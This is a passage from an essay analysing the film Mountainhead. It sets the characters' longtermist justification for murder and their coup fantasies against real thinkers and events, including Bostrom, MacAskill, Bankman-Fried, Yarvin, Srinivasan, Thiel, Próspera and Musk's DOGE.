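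But Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care about safety far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone can now cause or prevent last for years or decades. If a good future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth as much as 10 million years of it, which is far more than a five-year delay would lose. By this reasoning, a utilitarian should approve of Jeff, who wants to put safeguards on a company whose product is bringing down governments.

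Bostrom has since given Randall's side a better argument. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now. About 60 million of them die each year, and an AI far more capable than humans might cure much of what kills them. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and concludes that people alive today could reasonably accept a substantial risk of catastrophe to get the benefits sooner.

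Randall is such a patient, which is the best reason to sympathize with him. A year's delay to a real cure for death would be terrible, even without counting trillions of hypothetical future people. But Bostrom asks what would be best for living people in general, while Randall is willing to sacrifice many of them, first to Traam's deepfakes and then to his own timetable.

### Bankman-Fried's bet

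Chow links Randall's reasoning to a bet that Bankman-Fried said he would take. In the 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying the existing one. Bankman-Fried wanted assurance that the second Earth would add to the total, and asked how anyone could be sure of the odds. He then accepted the hypothetical, and kept to his answer when Cowen proposed playing the game repeatedly.

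Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02, because the player has a 51 per cent chance of doubling the number and otherwise loses everything. After ten rounds the expected number is up by about 22 per cent, but the player has about a one in 840 chance of winning all ten and ending up with 1,024 Earths. Any loss along the way leaves none. Cowen suggested that Bankman-Fried would gamble the world into nonexistence, and he replied that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence".

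Some effective altruists had admired his appetite for risk. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* quotes a podcast introduction that called his high-risk approach to philanthropy "totally rational". A second billion dollars does little for one person's comfort, while charities might do almost as much good with it as with the first, so a donor can reasonably take risks that a private saver should refuse. This reasoning works for a donor's own money when other donors are still giving, but not for staking the whole world, because nobody would be left to make up the loss.

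It does not extend to other people's money either. At Bankman-Fried's sentencing for fraud in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan called him "a man willing to flip a coin" over the survival of life on Earth, according to a courtroom report in Cowen (2024), *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. He added that the customer funds Bankman-Fried had risked were not Bankman-Fried's to use. Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years, as Confino (2024) notes in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*.

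Chow's comparison fits the way both men trade present people for a calculated gain, but it fits less well on the subject of death. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that research on extending life did not appeal to him much, and agreed that a society can produce new happy people more cheaply than it can keep old ones alive. A utilitarian of that kind would see little point in killing Jeff to save Randall, because he would count each of them as one life.

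### Whether longtermists could approve

William MacAskill, the philosopher who introduced Bankman-Fried to effective altruism, rejects this sort of trade. Talking about careers in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, he told Mounk that people should not do things that are "seriously common-sense unethical" and inflict great harm. He makes the same point about the distant future in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), warning that calculations that justify harming people for good results are almost never right in practice. He thinks longtermism gives people a special reason to prevent catastrophes but does not permit them to kill.

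Hilary Greaves and MacAskill include a similar limit in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argue that when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose something close to the best option for the future, even if it requires some personal sacrifice. But they apply this only when the choice breaks no serious side-constraint, meaning a rule against acts such as killing an innocent person, so their argument does not justify killing Jeff.

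Critics reply that the limit has to come from outside the calculation. The Daily Eudemon's *The New Moral Mathematics* objects that if killing a million people would cut the risk of extinction by 0.0001 per cent, the theory requires killing them, so long as nothing else goes wrong. That cut is one in a million, so the expected number of lives saved equals the number of people killed if the future holds a trillion people, and the conspirators expect trillions.

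*The rights objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023) discusses this problem for utilitarians. One standard utilitarian answer is that people who let themselves kill whenever they calculate that it is for the best will make many terrible mistakes, and that the world goes better when people respect rights. Randall and Ven illustrate this answer, since their calculation is bad and they have strong motives to believe it. But the answer doesn't settle what a utilitarian should do if the calculation were sound. A longtermist who believes in rights can still refuse to kill, while a strict utilitarian, as Bankman-Fried professed to be, can only say that such a case will hardly ever arise.

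MacAskill described Bankman-Fried to Mounk as arrogant and corrupted by success. He drew the further lesson that nobody should trust even a good person to act well with great power, and that institutions need oversight and checks. Ven's board and the US government are both checks on him, and Jeff wants to use them.

### Does the film examine effective altruism?

In Review Online complains that Armstrong never seriously scrutinizes effective altruism, although its critic also writes that the three men "Effective Altruist their way" to a killing. The newsletter review *“Mountainhead” Inconsistently Skewers Our Tech Overlords* finds instead that the film skewers the philosophy well, because the farce exposes the men's suspect motives and poor execution.

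The complaint is mostly right. The film shows three people misusing a style of argument, and nobody in the house can defend the better version. Souper comes closest when he corrects Randall on Kant, but he wants an investment, so he drops the point. A viewer would not learn that most longtermists reject the murder, or why some philosophers think longtermist theory has trouble rejecting it.

Armstrong does make one sharp point about effective altruism, perhaps without meaning to. The movement is best known for paying for malaria nets, which trials have shown to save lives at a known cost. In a speech that Walsh quotes, Ven sneers at people who go around "solving malaria" and says he would prefer "one big upgrade on the whole world". He rejects the part of the philosophy that depends on evidence and keeps the part where he can make up the numbers. Critics of effective altruism have long worried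 that it would drift in that direction, and Ven is a good example of what they feared.

### The contract in the sauna

The men justify killing Jeff to themselves, but their attempts fail. According to Sportskeeda, they try to throw him off a stairwell and then try to smother him with a pillow. When he hides in the sauna, they barricade him in, pour in gasoline and threaten him with a lighter. Jeff saves himself by scribbling down terms that give them Bilter. They work out the details and let him go the next morning, after he signs.

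The three men may have believed the argument despite their clumsiness, since people often shrink from things they think they ought to do, and these men cannot manage most physical tasks. Taking the contract could also be consistent with the argument, because a utilitarian should prefer any deal that secures the future without a death. But the men, who claimed to have reasoned from first principles, had not found this obvious alternative before Jeff thought of it, with gasoline around him.

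The contract also does not remove the danger they said Jeff posed. Courts do not usually enforce agreements that people sign under threat of death, and Jeff tells Ven that he will fight this one. Any threat he posed to trillions of people on Saturday night therefore remains on Sunday morning. Ven responds by offering him a genuine partnership. Jeff accepts on condition that they cut Randall out, and warns that he will eventually try to force Ven out as well, which excites Ven. According to Soap Central, Armstrong said on a podcast that he had wanted the tone of "an accommodation being made".

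Mullally concludes that the philosophy is a lie the men tell themselves and everyone else. That seems right about Ven, who gives up the argument as soon as he has a better offer. Randall is a harder case, because his fear of death is real and he may have talked himself into the rest. But the new partnership joins Bilter to Traam under Ven's control, which should bring uploading closer. If Randall had cared about the trillions, he would have reason to be pleased, yet he looks dejected as he rides away after watching the two men make their deal.

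## The plan to overthrow and run governments

Before the three men turn on Jeff, they spend much of the evening choosing countries to take over. The scheme grows out of a phone call from the US President about Traam. Ven won't limit the network, and the friends are unimpressed by the President, who is only an "arrangement of carbon" like everyone else in a line quoted in *Mountainhead Is a Shallow Satire of Tech Billionaires* (Suderman, 2025). Randall is left out of the call, and he has just seen Jeff overtake him in wealth. According to Carnegie Council, these two humiliations send him into overdrive, talking of coups and power cuts around the world.

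The men consider buying a country such as Haiti, "relocating" its people and turning it into their own state, according to Mullally. They also consider a coup at home. In *‘Succession’ Creator Goes After Tech Oligarchs in Delicious Satire, ‘Mountainhead’*, Coyle quotes one of them as saying, "Coup-out the U.S.? That's a pretty big enchilada," and compares the men to children playing the board game Risk. Randall then puts Souper on a video call with an Argentine power-broker to discuss a coup there, and the friends decide that Souper will be Argentina's president, or its chief executive. They forget these plans once they decide Jeff is their real problem.

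### Why founders should rule

The men argue that nation-states are failing and that people who have built great companies would govern better. Governments in the film are close to collapse, but largely because of the video tools of Ven, one of the men who want to take over.

The claim to competence is also weak. Souper's friends offer him control of Argentina, a country of about 46 million people, after he has spent the weekend failing to find investors for a meditation app. Nobody says how he would collect taxes, command the army or keep the hospitals open, or why Argentines would obey him. In Review Online asks what the men would put in place of the nation-state and guesses at some corporate form of government, a world empire run by technologists, or chaos until a new order emerges.

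The Haitian plan has the added problem that nobody has the right to sell Haiti. A government can sell land or mining rights, but not its citizens' right to live in their own country. Haiti is also an unfortunate choice for Ven because Haitians won their independence in 1804 through a successful slave revolt, and he defends the bloodshed by saying that nobody can halt a slave revolt halfway.

Jeff would keep nation-states for a while longer but doesn't develop the point. He could have told his friends that they depend on the state more than most people do. Their fortunes consist mainly of shares, which have value because courts enforce property rights, so a billionaire who helps to destroy those courts may end up owning very little.

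Events at the house undermine the plan more effectively than Jeff's objections do. At one point the water stops running. Souper hurries his guests into his bunker and tells Ven not to waste food, while Randall, who has been promoting power cuts abroad, can't boil an egg.

### Yarvin's corporate states

Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who used to blog as Mencius Moldbug, has made the best-known case for government by chief executive. In *Patchwork*, Yarvin (2008) proposes that tens or even hundreds of thousands of tiny sovereign states should replace today's governments as these break down. A joint-stock corporation would own each state and govern it "without regard to the residents' opinions". Its shareholders would choose a chief executive, whose decisions would be final.

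Yarvin expects residents to do well anyway. The corporation makes money by raising the value of its land, and land is valuable where people want to live. Anyone who dislikes the government can move to another state. A badly run state would therefore lose residents and money, and its shareholders would replace the chief executive.

This mechanism needs many small states close together. If 100,000 of them shared the world's 8 billion people, each would have 80,000 on average, and Argentina would become several hundred competing states. Souper's friends want to give him the whole country, so Argentines could escape him only by emigrating.

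Yarvin doesn't recommend a coup either. He warns that innovations in sovereignty are dangerous and advises starting small. He also follows Robert Filmer, a 17th-century defender of absolute monarchy, in thinking that people who want stable government should accept whoever already rules. By that reasoning, Souper shouldn't overthrow Argentina's president, but if he succeeded, Argentines should accept his rule. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Yarvin says that a corporation's claim to its territory rests on "stable and exclusive military control", which would make a usurper legitimate once he had that control.

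The economist Luigi Zingales doubts that the threat of leaving would restrain such rulers. In McLean and Zingales (2025), *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?*, an episode of the podcast he presents with the journalist Bethany McLean, he says that a driver who dislikes Tesla can buy a Mercedes, but moving to another country is hard. He also mentions Yarvin's claim that an average chief executive would govern better than politicians do. Zingales's native Italy tried an exceptionally successful businessman, Silvio Berlusconi, and Zingales thinks he governed terribly. That example counts against so sweeping a claim, though it doesn't show that every executive would fail.

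Compact's *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch* argues that Yarvin misunderstands companies, because a chief executive is not sovereign and works under tighter constraints than many elected leaders. It argues that a state that really copied a corporation would become an oligarchy, which Yarvin also dislikes. Four rich friends choosing Argentina's next president would be an example of oligarchy.

Yarvin's later writing is closer to the film. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* describes Yarvin's story of a "startup state", in which the head of two groundbreaking companies takes over an existing government with staff who know nothing about governing. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* argues that the early Yarvin had tried to guard against the horrors of 20th-century dictatorship, and that he dropped those safeguards when he saw a chance of political victory. Randall and Ven also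 want a ruler and have no interest in safeguards.

### Leaving the state instead of seizing it

Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wants people to found new countries by agreement. His book The Network State describes the method in *On Network States*. A founder gathers an online community around a shared moral idea. Its members learn to act together, then jointly pay for homes, offices and shops in many parts of the world. If the community becomes large and rich enough, an existing government may recognise it as a state.

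In Srinivasan's proposal, everyone consents by applying to join and signing a contract that accepts the rules, and anyone can leave at any time to start a rival society. He thinks any form of government is legitimate within the community if its members have agreed to it. The surrounding country handles policing until the new state wins recognition. A coup in Argentina would fail his test because it would put 46 million people under a founder they had never agreed to follow.

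Srinivasan's scheme also has gaps. Children born in a network state will not have signed anything, and a member whose home, money and friends all belong to the community may find it hard to leave. He concedes that consent is "trickier" with a company like Google, which most of the world can hardly avoid. Traam has 4 billion users, so the same problem applies to Ven even before he takes over a government.

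Peter Thiel's best-known remark on the subject sounds more like Randall. "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible," he wrote in *The Education of a Libertarian* (Cato Unbound, 2009). He blamed the growth of welfare and the extension of the vote to women for making capitalist democracy impossible, then added after objections that no class of people should lose the vote.

In the rest of the essay, Thiel hoped that people could escape politics in cyberspace, outer space or settlements on the ocean. He disliked politics because it means "interfering with other people's lives without their consent", and he recommended peaceful projects instead. A coup interferes with people's lives about as much as politics can, so Randall could not use this argument to defend one.

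He would enjoy one sentence near the end, though, where Thiel says that the fate of the world may depend on a single person who builds "the machinery of freedom". A man who believes he is that person may stop seeking other people's agreement. Thiel himself later returned to politics by lawful means, speaking for Donald Trump at the 2016 Republican convention and giving about $15 million to support J. D. Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

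### Próspera and the Bahamas

Próspera, a privately run city on the Honduran island of Roatán, shows that it can be hard to distinguish founding a new government from seizing power from an existing one. Its investors include funds backed by Thiel and Marc Andreessen. People who move there sign an agreement to follow its rules, much as Srinivasan recommends. But the city also needed Honduras to give up some of its authority over the land, and Hondurans still dispute whether they agreed to that.

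The country's Supreme Court rejected the first law for such zones in 2012. Congress dismissed four of the judges two months later and passed a revised law in 2013. A new Congress repealed that law in 2022, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional. Próspera kept operating and demanded up to $10.8 billion in compensation through international arbitration, about two-thirds of Honduras's annual budget at the time. In January 2026 the presidency returned to the National Party, which had created the zones, so the company may now have a more sympathetic government.

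Próspera's supporters reasonably argue that countries learn from local experiments. Zingales accepts this and gives the example of Shenzhen, where China tried out market reforms before extending them. But the Chinese government ran that experiment and could have ended it, whereas Honduras has tried to end Próspera and faces an enormous bill. The residents' signed consent also does not resolve the objections of Hondurans outside Próspera, including those in the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock, who feared losing their land.

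In Review Online recalls that Sam Bankman-Fried considered paying off the $9 billion national debt of the Bahamas, where he had moved FTX. Its critic sees the same urge to build nations in the plan for Argentina. Paying off the debt would have been a simpler and far kinder way to gain influence over a country than staging a coup, and Bahamians might have welcomed it. But their government also regulated FTX, and it would have struggled to be strict with the man who had rescued its budget.

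### Musk's joke and Musk's government job

In July 2020 a Twitter user accused the United States of organising a coup in Bolivia so that Elon Musk could get lithium for Tesla's batteries. Musk replied, "We will coup whoever we want! Deal with it," and later deleted the post. It was probably a joke, and there is no good evidence that he was involved in the fall of Bolivia's president in 2019. But it is as crude as anything the men in the film say, and he posted it publicly more than four years before Armstrong had the idea for the film.

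Musk's work in the US government overlapped with Armstrong's writing of the script. Trump announced the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, in November 2024 and created it by executive order on 20 January 2025. Musk led it in practice. His team entered federal agencies, cancelled contracts, pushed out staff and helped to dismantle USAID, the foreign aid agency. Much of this happened while Armstrong was finishing the script and filming, so he could have known how DOGE began but not how it would turn out.

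Yarvin had proposed something similar in 2012, called RAGE (Retire All Government Employees). McLean and Zingales also quote Vance, who mentioned Yarvin on a podcast in 2021 and advised Trump to replace civil servants with "our people". China Heritage's *Contra Trump* lists a Washington Post headline from May 2025, "Curtis Yarvin helped inspire DOGE. Now he scorns it." Yarvin's influence is hard to measure, because American conservatives had wanted to shrink the civil service long before he started blogging.

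DOGE was not a coup, because Trump had promised during his campaign to give Musk such a role, won the election, and could dismiss Musk whenever he liked. Judges also blocked some of DOGE's actions. But Musk, like the men in the film, believed that success in business qualifies a person to remake a government he barely knows.

Musk had talked of saving $2 trillion, but federal spending rose in the 2025 fiscal year even though the federal workforce shrank by about 9 per cent over the calendar year. He said goodbye at the White House on 30 May, the day before HBO showed *Mountainhead*. DOGE's temporary organisation was due to run until 4 July 2026, but in November 2025 Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel and a former partner at Andreessen's firm, told Reuters that it no longer existed as a centralised body. Some of its staff found other government jobs. In December 2025, Musk said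 that DOGE had been "somewhat successful" and that he would not do it again.

### Is the satire too late, or too shallow?

Berman thinks real events have left Armstrong little to expose. Satirists often show what powerful people say when they think nobody is listening, but she argues that such men, "especially in the DOGE era", no longer hide what they think. Musk's post and Thiel's essay support her argument, since both men published their views under their own names.

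Suderman, writing for the libertarian magazine Reason, makes nearly the opposite complaint: real technology billionaires have more conviction and a stranger, deeper philosophy than Armstrong gives them, and the script offers little beyond the idea that they are lucky nerds who think they are gods. He is largely right about government. Yarvin worries at length about how a corporate state could stay stable, and Srinivasan sets out stages and conditions. Randall and Ven do nothing comparable, so viewers never hear the arguments that attract intelligent people to these ideas.

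Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) gives a reason to doubt Berman's view that everything is already in the open. It discusses an essay Thiel wrote for a 2004 conference that draws on the philosopher Leo Strauss to suggest that a society may have to do ugly things to survive and should keep them hidden. If some of these men hold back their real views, a writer can add something by imagining their private conversations. The article also finds their ideas self-serving but partly sincere, which is closer to Suderman's view than to Armstrong's script.

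Armstrong handles motives better than ideas. Nobody would admit in a manifesto that he wanted to topple governments because his friends had left him out of a phone call. Readers of Thiel or Yarvin can judge their arguments, but they can't see how envy, boredom and flattery might change them late at night among friends.

### The forgotten coup

In Review Online complains that the film drops its Argentine plot. Armstrong sets up a coup, gets some jokes out of it and moves on. The critic compares the film unfavourably with *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy about nuclear war, in which all the strands come together at the end.

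The men treat Argentina as a game and drop it as soon as Randall's own survival is at stake, which is arguably how such men would treat a real country. Musk's four months in Washington make this reading more convincing than it would have been when Armstrong wrote the script. After he returned to his companies, the people who had relied on USAID still could not go back to the way things were.

This explains why the characters forget Argentina, but not why Armstrong does. He shows the damage from Traam through the news on the men's phones. A single report from Buenos Aires, after they had stopped caring, would have shown the harm their game had done.
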